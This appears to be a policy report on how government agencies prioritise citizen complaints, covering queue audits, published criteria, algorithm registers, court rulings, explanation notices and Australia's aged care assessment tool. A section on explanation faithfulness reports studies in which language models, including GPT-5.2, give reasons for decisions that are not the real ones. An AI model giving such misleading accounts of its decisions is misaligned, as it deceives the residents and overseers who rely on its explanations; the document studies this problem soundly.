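Software can also learn an order from past cases. Aldridge and colleagues designed agents that choose whether to escalate, batch or defer a complaint to the buildings department, with a reward for treating neighbourhoods equally. The reward reduced speed by 4 to 7 percent. The researchers acknowledge that it measures equal treatment relative to the number of complaints, so it carries over differences in reporting between neighbourhoods unless someone corrects the numbers first. Such a system is also harder to write down as a rule, because even if the agency published the reward and the information the software uses, nobody could work out a case's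 place in the queue from them by hand.

### A test an auditor can run

A written priority rule is useful only if staff follow it. In American courts, handling cases in a consistent order also helps an agency defend delays. An auditor can use ordinary case records to check whether staff follow the rule, looking at each case's class, area, report date, the date someone first dealt with it and any recorded override. The class must be the one staff could see when they decided which case to handle next. New York's inspectors, for example, learn how dangerous a tree is only when they arrive, so it would be unfair to blame them for not visiting the riskiest trees first.

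The auditor first compares the waits and the shares of cases handled across classes, including cases that nobody handled. Both should follow the order in the rule. Some of the unhandled cases will be duplicates, which the auditor should remove before concluding that staff dropped cases. In New York, this step alone would have shown that hazards came before illegal tree damage, contrary to the published targets.

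The next step is to check the order within each class. Suppose five reports of the same class arrive in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the rule is oldest first.

| Order handled | Cases overtaken by a later one | Cases that overtook an earlier one | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0 | Staff followed the rule |
| E, A, B, C, D | 4 | 1 | One case jumped the queue |
| B, C, D, E, A | 1 | 4 | Staff forgot or postponed one case |

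The auditor needs to count both the cases that were overtaken by later ones and the cases that overtook earlier ones, because either count alone can make a single exception look like general disorder. Liu and Garg report only the first. Inspectors in New York use a screen that sorts reports by category and then by age, yet 29.2 percent of 102,560 tree hazards they inspected from 2019 to 2023 waited while an inspector dealt with a later hazard in the same borough. Even so, the department's delays fitted a simulation in which inspectors stayed near the front of the queue. With 100 reports waiting and ten inspections to make, the simulated inspectors chose at random from roughly the oldest 23. Grouping nearby trees into one trip could produce such a pattern.

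If the rule is more complicated than oldest first, the auditor can replay it. For each working day, they apply the written rule to the cases that were open that morning and compare the cases it selects with those staff handled. If staff handled ten of 100 open cases and seven match, they were mostly following the rule, since a random choice would match only one on average.

Finally, the auditor examines the exceptions. Suppose an agency handled 10,000 cases in a year, 800 of them out of order, and staff recorded a reason for 600 of those. If the other 200 are spread across districts in proportion to their caseloads, the most likely problem is poor record-keeping. But if 90 of them come from a district with a tenth of all cases, where 20 would be expected, the auditor should read those 90 files and find out who asked for each case to go first.

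## Deciding how much of the priority rule to publish

An auditor inside an agency can compare its priority rule with its case records, but residents can do so only if the agency publishes information about them, and a partial disclosure can mislead residents. For example, New York City's published targets for tree inspections put illegal damage ahead of hazards, but its inspectors generally put hazards first.

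An agency could publish six kinds of information. The examples below come from the invented parks department and from Enschede's software for street reports.

| What the agency publishes | Example | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That software is used | "Software reads your report and picks a category" | A resident can ask for a person to check the category |
| An entry in an algorithm register | Purpose, type of model, data, supplier, human checks | A journalist can find out which agencies use such software and what to ask them |
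| The criteria | Hanging branches come before pruning | A resident can see why a neighbour's case went first, and a council can debate the order |
| The weights and thresholds | A day's delay to an urgent report counts as nine days' delay to a routine one; scores below 40 percent go to a person | A court can check one case against the rule, and a researcher can replay a year of them |
| The code and test results | The program, and its errors on cases with known answers | A researcher can look for faults in the software |
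| Performance data | Waits, errors and unhandled cases, by class and district | Anyone can see whether the agency follows its rule and who waits longest |

More technical disclosure isn't always more useful. Enschede's entry in the Algorithm Register gives the method, the 40 percent threshold and a link to the code, but not how often the software picks the wrong category, which a programmer couldn't learn from reading the code. The city also withholds the past reports it trained the software on, because they may contain personal data, so nobody can rebuild the classifier from the code alone.

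Performance data is the easiest kind of information to understand and the hardest to abuse. Knowing that half of hazard inspections happen within two days, for example, does not help anyone jump the queue. An agency can publish this data while keeping the other kinds secret, although it should merge any groups so small that the figures could identify someone.

### Wording a report to gain priority

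Officials who want to keep criteria secret often argue that people will adapt their requests to fit them. Suppose the parks department announces that answering yes to "Could it fall on someone?" makes a report urgent. If one in four people with a routine report then answers yes, urgent reports rise from four to five a day and routine ones fall from four to three. The formula from the New York study gives the waits the department could promise with 90 percent reliability.

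| | Urgent reports | Routine reports |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 1.5 days | 4.6 days |
| One in four exaggerates; inspectors divided as before | 4.6 days | 1.5 days |
| One in four exaggerates; inspectors divided afresh | 1.4 days | 5.6 days |

If the department does nothing about exaggeration, people with real hazards are promised a time three times as long. If it notices and divides its inspectors again by the square-root rule, people who answered honestly about routine problems wait about a day longer. The size of the harm depends on how many people exaggerate and how closely the department watches.

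*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how people use AI to make requests. The study looked for surges in 12 countries and kept only those that an official or a credible outside source had attributed to AI. It considered 2,288 services and found 84 such cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 87 percent of the cases, people had used language models to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply, then handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

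The study doesn't show that AI caused the surges. Only 25 cases have figures for the number of requests, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. It also doesn't show that anyone exploited published criteria. None of the dozens of fields recorded for each case covers whether the agency had published its priority rule, and most of the cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith.

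Chatbots make the worry about people gaming a published rule more plausible for some services. If a letter's wording decides its priority, a chatbot can now supply the right wording for free. Schmitz and colleagues judge the risk highest where a successful request is worth money and difficulty used to put people off, as with court claims and tax returns. Street repairs probably face less of this risk than benefits do, because people who report potholes don't receive money when they are filled.

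Secrecy is a weak defence, since anyone can guess that a letter about hunger will be handled faster than one about a change of address. It also encourages people to follow rules that don't exist. Chicago residents, for example, file the same complaint repeatedly because they wrongly believe that it moves them up the queue.

Nobody seems to have measured how much people exaggerate their reports after an agency publishes its criteria. A city could find out by publishing them in half its districts first, then comparing the two halves by the share of "urgent" reports that inspectors rate as routine. With 400 urgent reports in each half, shares of 20 and 30 percent would differ by too much to attribute to chance.

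### Criteria that are hard to fake

An agency can also choose criteria that clever wording won't change.

| Criterion | Can the writer change it? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "A branch could fall on someone" | Yes | A photo, then the inspector's own rating |
| Number of complaints | Yes, by complaining again | Count each problem once |
| Traffic on the road | No | The city's own traffic counts |
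| Date of the first report | No | The time that the software recorded |
| Illness | Sometimes, with a forged certificate | Ask the doctor named on it |
| "I have no money for food" | Yes | A phone call the same day |

In Brazil, some people have tried to claim disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and the government responded with better detection tools. Confirming a certificate with its issuer would work even if the forgeries became perfect.

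Inspection removes most of the reward for exaggerating a street problem. In New York, the inspector's rating of a tree sets the deadline for the work, whatever the original report claimed, so someone who exaggerates gets an early visit but not an early repair. That visit still takes an inspection slot from an honest person that day, so the agency should record how often inspectors disagree with the report. Fines would be a mistake, because many people can't judge whether a branch is dangerous, and the threat of a fine might stop them from reporting it.

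Governments facing a surge often use blunter measures. In 14 of the 84 cases they made it harder to submit a request. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Such measures are quick and usually work, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that they put off poorer and less digitally skilled people most.

### Fraud checks and security

The case for secrecy is stronger when the rule decides whom to investigate. If a benefits agency announces that it examines every claim above €5,000, dishonest claimants will keep their claims just below that amount. The Dutch government's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter to parliament, therefore lets agencies leave selection criteria out of the national register if potential fraudsters could misuse them. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance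 for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold information that would help people game a process or would harm law enforcement.

These reasons justify withholding a threshold, but not hiding that the checks exist. Britain publishes a record of the tool that rates vehicle-testing garages for risk so that inspectors know which to visit first. According to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the tool looks for signs that a garage is breaking the testing rules. A garage that learns this can do little except follow the rules.

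An agency can also test whether its criteria have leaked. Suppose it can examine 1,000 claims a month and picks 800 with its software and 200 at random. It finds errors in 30 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. If a year later the figures are 18 percent and 5 percent, errors are as common as before but the software has become worse at finding them, perhaps because people have learned which criteria it uses. The random group also shows whether the software singles out people who did nothing wrong, which matters more to most claimants.

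Total secrecy can make a system hard to defend in court, as the Dutch state found with its System Risk Indication (SyRI), which linked data from several agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Wieringa's *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* treats the resulting lawsuit as a landmark. The state withheld the risk model and its indicators from both the public and the court, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked. The state might have been able to defend withholding these details from the public if it had disclosed them to the court.

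An agency can withhold details from the public and still give them to an independent regulator. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes how China requires companies to file detailed assessments of their algorithms with regulators, who publish only short summaries. The Chinese system covers private firms and serves state control more than public scrutiny, but a fraud agency could divide its information in the same way.

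Publishing code raises a separate security problem, because attackers can search it for weaknesses. A city can publish a rule such as "hanging branches before pruning" without this risk, because the rule reveals nothing about its servers.

### Suppliers, complexity and staff discretion

A supplier may own the code, but it rarely has a good claim to the priority rule. The agency decided, or should have decided, that a hanging branch matters nine times as much as an overgrown one and that pruning requests can wait, and it can publish those choices without publishing any code. The agency can also secure the right to disclose the code by writing it into the contract before it buys, when it has the most bargaining power. Another option is to use open-source software, as Enschede does.

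Few residents will understand code or weights, and many don't want to. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*, a May 2023 survey, 40 percent of respondents felt not at all able to give their views on the city's algorithms. But residents can benefit from published details they never read, as most people do from auditors' reports, because others can examine them. Bagchi's *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), written for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, uses the Dutch register and other public documents to examine whether the ten largest municipalities follow data protection law when they use algorithms. The agency can write a plain summary for residents and put the details below it, as British records do. The Dutch justice ministry helps its organisations write register texts that people with intermediate Dutch can follow.

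The objection about staff discretion is stronger. An employee who knows that residents can quote the rule may follow it even when it makes no sense, such as by leaving a wheelchair user stuck at home because the broken pavement outside is classed as "routine". Very precise weights probably make this worse, because a score can look like a final decision. The remedy is to publish supervisors' power to override the rule along with the rule itself, and to report each year how often they used it, where and why.

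### What courts have ordered agencies to disclose

Courts in five European countries have ruled on how much of a government algorithm people may see.

| Court | Software | What people may see |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Council of State, 2017 | AERIUS, which calculates nitrogen pollution in protected nature areas | The choices, data and assumptions, without having to ask |
| Italian Council of State, 2019 | A program that posted teachers to schools | The full rule, including its priorities and data |
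| French Constitutional Council, 2020 | Universities' tools for ranking applicants | The criteria, once the admissions round is over |
| Swedish administrative court of appeal, by 2020 | Trelleborg's program for welfare decisions | The source code |
| Spanish Supreme Court, 2025 | BOSCO, which checks who qualifies for cheaper electricity | The source code |

The Dutch case concerned permits for activities such as livestock farming. People who wanted to challenge a permit could not check the calculation behind it, which put them at a disadvantage against the government. The Council of State ordered ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, on time and in an accessible form, but did not order them to publish the code.

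In Italy, the education ministry's software posted some teachers far from home without regard to their preferences. In 2017 a regional court ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code, after the ministry had offered only a description. Two years later the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that a rule written as software is still a legal rule. It said people must be able to learn how the rule works, including the priorities it applies, and judges must be able to review it. In a second ruling that year, the Council of State rejected the suppliers' claim to confidentiality. It reasoned that a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with doing so.

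The Swedish and Spanish cases went further and concerned the code itself. The Swedish municipality of Trelleborg refused to give a journalist the code of its program for handling welfare applications. The court treated the code as an official document, which anyone can access under Swedish law. In Spain, the foundation Civio spent years seeking the code of BOSCO. Lower courts accepted the government's arguments about intellectual property and security, but the Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025.

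None of these rulings concerned a queue. The Dutch and Italian courts wanted to protect people who were challenging a decision, so their rulings would be of little help to a resident waiting for a road repair. The Swedish and Spanish rulings rest on the public's right of access to information, which doesn't depend on whether the software has affected the person asking. They are therefore more promising for a journalist who wants to know how a city ranks its potholes, at least in those two countries.

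### What registers have achieved

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city algorithm registers in September 2020. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), critics soon pointed out that both mostly listed uncontentious software and left out subjects such as welfare fraud. National registers are larger but have similar gaps.

The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) counted 1,450 descriptions from 513 organisations on 5 June, up from 1,034 the previous July. Only 41 concerned high-risk AI systems, while 653 concerned "impactful" algorithms and 757 "other" ones, so over half of the entries cover software classed as less important. Of the 342 municipalities, 148 had published no descriptions and Amsterdam had published 69.

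Nobody knows how many algorithms are missing from the register. Open State's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) estimated that agencies had published 2 percent of their impactful algorithms after two years. The register has grown considerably since, but the estimate suggests that it is still far from complete. *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025), by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), called for compulsory registration. The government declined two months later. In the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the responsible minister preferred agreements between agencies and asked government auditors to test how complete and accurate the entries are.

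Britain made its records compulsory for central government in 2024. There were over 70 by May 2025 and 125 by the time of the 2026 article *Designing transparency for government AI*. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, departments have published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. But each department decides for itself which tools qualify. Pi and colleagues found that nobody reviews the records before publication and that departments face no penalty for leaving a tool out. Each organisation also decides when a change is big enough to require an update.

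Many fields are empty. DWP's *CMG Return Letters processing*, a record from December 2025, describes software that reads the address and reference number on about 5,000 child maintenance letters returned undelivered each month. The fields for performance, datasets and appeals all contain "N/A". A person steps in if the software can't read an address, but this check doesn't catch addresses that the software misreads. Misreading is listed as a danger in the department's own risk assessment, and the missing performance figure would show how often it happens.

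Enschede's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register leaves the impact assessment field blank, as do four similar entries about street reports. One of those four puts its software in the "impactful" category, while Enschede puts its own under "other". In a survey of the register's users, the top suggested improvement was fewer empty or badly completed fields. An agency that has a reason to leave a field empty should state it, so that readers can distinguish withheld information from an oversight.

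Hardly any residents read these entries. In the Amsterdam survey, 94 percent of respondents had never heard of the city's register. Once they knew about it, 39 percent said they would use it and 45 percent were unsure. Awareness in the city as a whole was probably even lower, because only 99 of the 200 people invited completed the survey and most of those were interested in the subject. Some respondents said a register would help them only if they already knew that an algorithm was involved in their case. By contrast, 90 percent wanted to be able to contest a decision made with an algorithm.

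Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups didn't find the entries very useful either, according to Peljto and colleagues' account of Nieuwenhuizen's *Algorithm Registers* (2025). Peljto and colleagues also report that only 5 percent of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights.

The registers seem to help the agencies most. To fill in an entry, officials have to ask why they use a system, what law allows it and what could go wrong. The Dutch consumer authority has a clearer picture of which algorithms it uses, partly because of the register, according to Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026). That is useful, but it doesn't tell a resident why a case is late.

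### Whether disclosure raises trust

Agencies often hope that openness will make people trust their software. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) used survey experiments to compare two kinds of openness: access, which lets outsiders examine the algorithm, and explanation, which gives the person the reasons for the result. Participants read about a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation had a clearer effect on trust than access did, and some of the effect extended to the official who took the decision. The results differed between the two situations, so they may not apply to others.

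Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for government*, asked senior officers of Japanese companies to imagine that an algorithm had rejected their grant application or selected their company for a tax inspection. Giving an explanation generally improved their view of the decision, but the kind that worked best differed between the two scenarios.

More detail can also reduce trust. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students on an online course whose essays received marks from a peer-grading algorithm. Among students who got lower marks than they expected, a short explanation of the method restored trust, but adding the detailed calculations reduced it again.

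These are mostly reactions to imagined decisions, and none of the experiments measured whether people trusted good systems more than bad ones. This is a serious gap because an explanation of a biased rule ought to lower trust. An agency that aims only for higher survey scores has a reason to make its explanations attractive rather than accurate. In the Boston research, an animation about an invented town raised trust in government.

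The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study of public attitudes in Britain, found that people wanted information before or during their contact with an algorithm when they thought more was at stake, and expected less information about uses that seemed harmless. A register entry that people have to search for doesn't meet their wish to be told before or during contact. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the British records increase understanding and trust, but its account of the work gives no results.

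### Street repairs, benefit letters and fraud checks

The three services below need different levels of disclosure because exaggeration is easy to check in the first, does little harm in the second and serious harm in the third.

| | Street repairs | Benefit letters | Fraud checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| That software is used | On the report form | In the reply to every letter | In general, and in any decision that follows a check |
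| Register entry | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a reason for each gap |
| Criteria | All | All themes that bring faster help | The kinds of data used, and those ruled out |
| Weights and thresholds | All | To auditors | To regulators, auditors and courts |
| Code | Yes, if the contract allows | To auditors | To regulators, auditors and courts |
| Test results and performance | By district and type of problem | By theme, including letters missed | By group, including random checks |

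For street repairs, the city should publish the whole rule, because an inspector sees the problem before anyone repairs it and a person who exaggerates gains little. The city would withhold only the personal data in past reports and the timetable of any patrols meant to catch people dumping rubbish.

For benefit letters, publishing the themes could do more good than harm. Some people in distress understate their problems or never mention them. If the agency writes "Tell us if you have no money for food, and someone will call you", more of them will say so. In the invented letter-scanner example, the lower threshold flagged 400 letters a day, 200 of them from people who needed urgent help, and missed another 50. If the notice prompted 20 of those 50 to write more plainly and 40 other people to exaggerate, the team would have 460 letters to read, 220 of them urgent. The share of correct flags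 would fall only from 50 to 48 percent, and 20 more people a day would get help. Exact thresholds wouldn't help letter writers, and they change too often to be worth publishing.

For fraud checks, the agency should tell the people affected what kinds of data the software uses, but not the combination that triggers a check. The Dutch data protection authority set five conditions for this kind of software. Agencies must look for discrimination beforehand and test for it regularly, and a person must properly consider the file before any legal effect follows. The selection itself must have no other significant effect, and the person selected must be able to find out about it if a decision follows. Agencies interviewed for a government study admitted that their decisions don't mention the selection, though some were working on it, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties'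 *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). National agencies have until the end of 2026 to register these tools and mention them in their privacy statements.

A criterion is also of little use to a fraudster once the agency has replaced it. The agency could publish each version of its selection rule a year or two after retiring it, with the number of people it picked out and the share who had done something wrong. Researchers could then check whether the agency treated people fairly.

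## Explaining one case's place in the queue and correcting mistakes

Residents can learn from a published rule how an agency orders cases in general, but not how it handled theirs. For that they need an individual explanation, a statement to one person of how and why the agency sorted, ranked or decided their case. These explanations also help the agency find mistakes, because the person who wrote a report is often the only one who can tell that the software misread it.

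### What a notice should contain

Suppose a resident writes to the invented parks department on Monday 2 March: "Tree roots have pushed up the pavement outside number 14. My father uses a wheelchair and can't get past." The form asks "Could it fall on someone?", and the resident answers no. The software files the report under root damage, which the department's rule treats as routine. A bad notice would look like this:

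> We have received your request 48213, and it is open. Our automated triage system has prioritised it under our policies. Please do not reply to this message.

All of this may be true, but the resident can't plan around it or find a mistake in it. A good notice for the same case would look like this:

> We have filed case 48213, which you reported on Monday 2 March, as tree roots damaging a pavement. Our software chose this category, mainly because of the words "roots" and "pavement". The north district tree inspection team has your case. It is routine because you told us that nothing could fall on someone. We inspect routine reports oldest first, and 18 are ahead of yours. A leaning tree or a hanging branch would make it urgent. A supervisor can also move a case forward if the damage stops someone leaving home. An inspector should visit by Monday 9 March. We keep to this time for nine in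 ten routine reports. After the visit we will send you a repair date, or the reason if we decide not to repair. If we have got something wrong, you can reply to this message or phone us, or ask someone to do it for you. An employee will answer within two working days, and your case will keep its place. If nobody has visited by 9 March, a supervisor will write to you.

The resident can now see that the department ranked the report by whether something could fall, and that nobody considered the wheelchair. The resident can get the case to a supervisor with a one-line reply.

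The department can write this explanation from its existing records if they include the category, the unit and whatever set the urgency. It can give a single date instead of a range because it guarantees routine reports a share of inspections.

### Where the reasons come from

An agency can produce the reasons in a notice in four ways.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read it from the rule | "Routine, because you answered no" | Covers only what the rule decides |
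| List the features that weighed most | "Mainly because of the word 'rubbish'" | The resident may not know what to do about it |
| State the smallest change that would alter the result | "A hanging branch would make it urgent" | The smallest change may be meaningless |
| Ask a language model to write it | A fluent paragraph about anything | The reason may not be the real one |

When a rule decides the result, the agency can best explain it by taking the reason from the rule, because that is the reason the software applied. But a classifier usually chooses the category, and no written rule covers that choice.

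With a simple classifier like the one in Enschede, staff can list the words that contributed most to its result, such as "rubbish" in the invented report "The rubbish bin is broken". They can't do this with a large language model.

Stating the smallest change works with any software that the agency can run again. Researchers call the changed version a counterfactual. If f(x) is the result for a report x, the counterfactual x′ is the version that solves

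minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where d measures how different the two versions are, for example by counting the changed words. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested a similar kind of explanation in its 2025 ruling on credit assessments.

In the bin report, removing the word "rubbish" lowers the total for waste from 2.01 to 0.81 and the total for street furniture from 1.92 to 1.62, so street furniture ranks first. But its score is only about 37 percent if the other categories stay the same. That is below Enschede's threshold of 40 percent, so the report would still go to an employee and nothing would change for the resident. Writing "bin" twice raises street furniture to about 45 percent, and the software would send the report straight to that department. Although this is mathematically correct, it is useless as advice to the resident. An agency should therefore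 look only for changes in the facts, such as a leaning tree, and ignore changes that only affect the wording.

### Whether a language model gives its real reasons

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasons language models give for their answers are accurate. Ten open models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. After answering, each model tried to make the smallest edit to the text that would change its answer, then answered again for the edited text. If the answer stayed the same, the model had been wrong about what its answer depended on.

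Each doubling in model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of changes that worked. When the researchers asked the model to name its key reasons before changing the text, its changes were smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but they altered the answer less often. An agency that judges explanations by how sensible they look could therefore choose the less accurate ones.

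The models in that study are old and small by current standards. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from fields such as health and business. A model decided the first case and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted its decision in the second case, with and without the explanation. If the explanation gives the real reason, the predictions should improve.

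The explanations improved predictions for every model, correcting between 11 and 37 percent of the wrong ones. For example, an increase from 80 to 86 correct predictions in 100 would mean that the explanations had fixed 6 of 20 errors, or 30 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same decision, even when the other models were stronger, so models seem to have some knowledge of how they decide.

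However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong (7.7 percent for GPT-5.2). In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

A city's letter would fail in the same way if it attributed a wait to the order of arrival when the neighbourhood had made the difference. Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models' misleading explanations were concealing bias. When models predicted people's incomes, for example, their explanations were most misleading about education and occupation, and no more misleading than usual about sex or race. But a wrong reason is just as bad for the resident when it conceals no bias.

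Stronger models have come out since, and their explanations may be better. But the same model can give different answers and reasons each time it runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, and asking for an explanation can make the answers worse. An agency should therefore store the result before asking for reasons. When an explanation names the smallest change to a report that would alter the result, the agency can run the changed report through the software and drop the explanation if the result stays the same. The safest use of a language model is to put recorded facts into plain words, or into another language, with software checking that every category, date and unit in the letter matches the record.

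### Amsterdam's trial of automated replies

Amsterdam tried a language model on replies explaining why a report needs no further action. This applies to between 25 and 30 percent of the reports the city receives, because it has already planned a solution, has a policy against the work or isn't responsible for the location. Staff answer all reports by hand, and residents can wait several days for one of these replies.

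Amsterdam's AI Lab built a system that looks up information in several municipal sources and has OpenAI's GPT-4o write a reply from what it finds. This is retrieval-augmented generation, and the lab calls its version "agentic" because the software chooses which sources to consult for each report. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Actively providing relevant information to citizens reporting issues in public spaces*, surveys and user tests showed that residents were generally open to AI replies to simple reports, as long as they could still turn to a person. They also wanted the process to be quick and simple, and the city to be open about its use of AI.

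The system was good at finding relevant information, but its tone and style needed work. The lab also listed the randomness of language models as an unsolved problem, and its ethics workshops identified a risk that people who write differently would get worse service. The lab recommended setting minimum standards for accuracy, tone and openness, then starting with small, controlled tests on duplicate reports and policy questions. The city's summary gives no figure for how often the replies were correct, so the evidence supports little more than further testing.

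Deciding who gets such a reply may be harder than writing it. Suppose 280 of 1,000 reports need no action. If the software recognises 90 percent of them, it replies correctly to 252 people. If it also mistakes 5 percent of the other 720 for reports that need no action, it tells 36 people with a real problem that the city won't do anything more. One in eight automated replies is then wrong, despite the low error rates. Each reply should therefore have a button that sends the case to an employee, and staff should read a sample of the reports that received automated replies.

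### Asking for a correction

A wrong category is usually easy to fix, but Zhou and colleagues found that users of Atlanta's chatbot had to start again after a mistake. It would be better to let residents pick another category on the case page, with the software's second choice at the top, without losing their case number or original date. An employee needs to check the change beforehand only if it would make the case more urgent.

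Someone who wants higher priority has to supply a fact that counts under the rule, or one that a supervisor can accept as a reason for an exception. The form can list the criteria and include a space for anything the agency missed. A supervisor who refuses should record the reason and send it to the resident. If 20 people in a month mention a wheelchair, the agency should probably add accessibility to its criteria instead of handling these cases as exceptions.

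The system should escalate a case to a supervisor automatically when it misses its date, unlike at USCIS, where applicants have to enquire. If a city handles 10,000 cases a month and meets its dates for 90 percent, supervisors have to look at 1,000 late cases. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours, or roughly one full-time job, which is manageable. Supervisors should not move every late case to the front, since that would make other cases late.

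If these steps fail, the resident needs a review by someone with the power to change the result. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offers no such review for its letter scanner. The reviewer should be someone other than the employee who first confirmed the result, and should read the resident's own words before seeing the software's result.

### When staff cannot change the result

Under Australia's Support at Home programme, which helps older people at home, an assessor visits or phones the person and enters details of their health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority. Staff could once replace the result, but since 1 November 2025 neither the assessor nor the delegate, who signs off the assessment, has been able to do so.

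Assessors could override the tool during its development, including in a 2022 trial with actors playing older people, and guidance from May 2025 still let them adjust results, according to HelloCare (2025). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) then narrowed the use of overrides to short-term programmes, transition care and residential care, according to papers it released under freedom-of-information law. The papers instruct assessors not to use an override to move someone from, for example, home support level 3 to level 4.

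The papers also include the consultancy Taylor Fry's review of data from a 2023 trial with 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before using it to determine anyone's funding. Its favourable view relied partly on the possibility that a person would still make the final decision, and it did not examine whether the tool was good enough to use without a human decision-maker.

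The department wanted consistency. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible, told a Senate inquiry that under the old system people with similar needs got vastly different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. The highest level made up 20 to 25 percent of approved packages nationally and as much as 60 percent in some places. Part of that gap could reflect real differences in need, but it is still a good reason not to leave everything to individual judgement. The case for banning overrides is weaker, because the department could allow them with a recorded reason and examine any office that used them far more often than the others.

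The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that delegates now only confirm that the information is accurate and run the algorithm, and that the notes assessors type in their own words don't affect the funding level. Under the European guidance on automated decisions, this would probably not count as human involvement, since the official can't change the outcome.

Staff may change the answers instead. HelloCare (2026) describes a Facebook group post in which an assessor admitted adjusting the inputs to get better results for clients. This is one anecdote, but it is easy to see why staff would be tempted. The record then describes the person falsely and doesn't show that staff disagreed with the result, so the department can't learn from the case.

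Nobody has established how often the results are wrong. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that errors compound because the tool combines 11 clinical tests. If each were right 95 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57 percent of people. This probably overstates the problem, since assessors use only the tests a person needs and one wrong test may not change the funding level. The article's better criticism is that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need.

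Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that in June 2026 the government created a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were. From 29 June, delegates could also send an assessment back to have its answers corrected, after which the algorithm runs again. Kathy Eagar, a professor and critic of the tool, called this a "potential workaround" in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. It helps when an assessor has entered a wrong answer, but not when the answers are right and the result is still unsuitable.

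Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that by early July the Senate had passed an opposition bill that would let assessors change results, although the governing Labor party opposed it. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the agency had used the tool.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The law still gave assessors no power to replace a result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", but it is a rules-based algorithm, according to the national audit office's (ANAO) report *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The tool is therefore opaque because of what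 the department had not published. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but it is unclear whether outside experts can reproduce a result from it.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

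### Whether reviewers correct the software

Even reviewers with the power to change a result may not use it. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions, and this automation bias may partly explain why the Russian operators approved nearly all of their classifier's labels.

In Australia, the department received 989 requests for review between the tool becoming mandatory and early June, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. By early June it had finished with 606 of the 989.

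| Outcome | Requests | Share of 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not stated | 65 | 11% |

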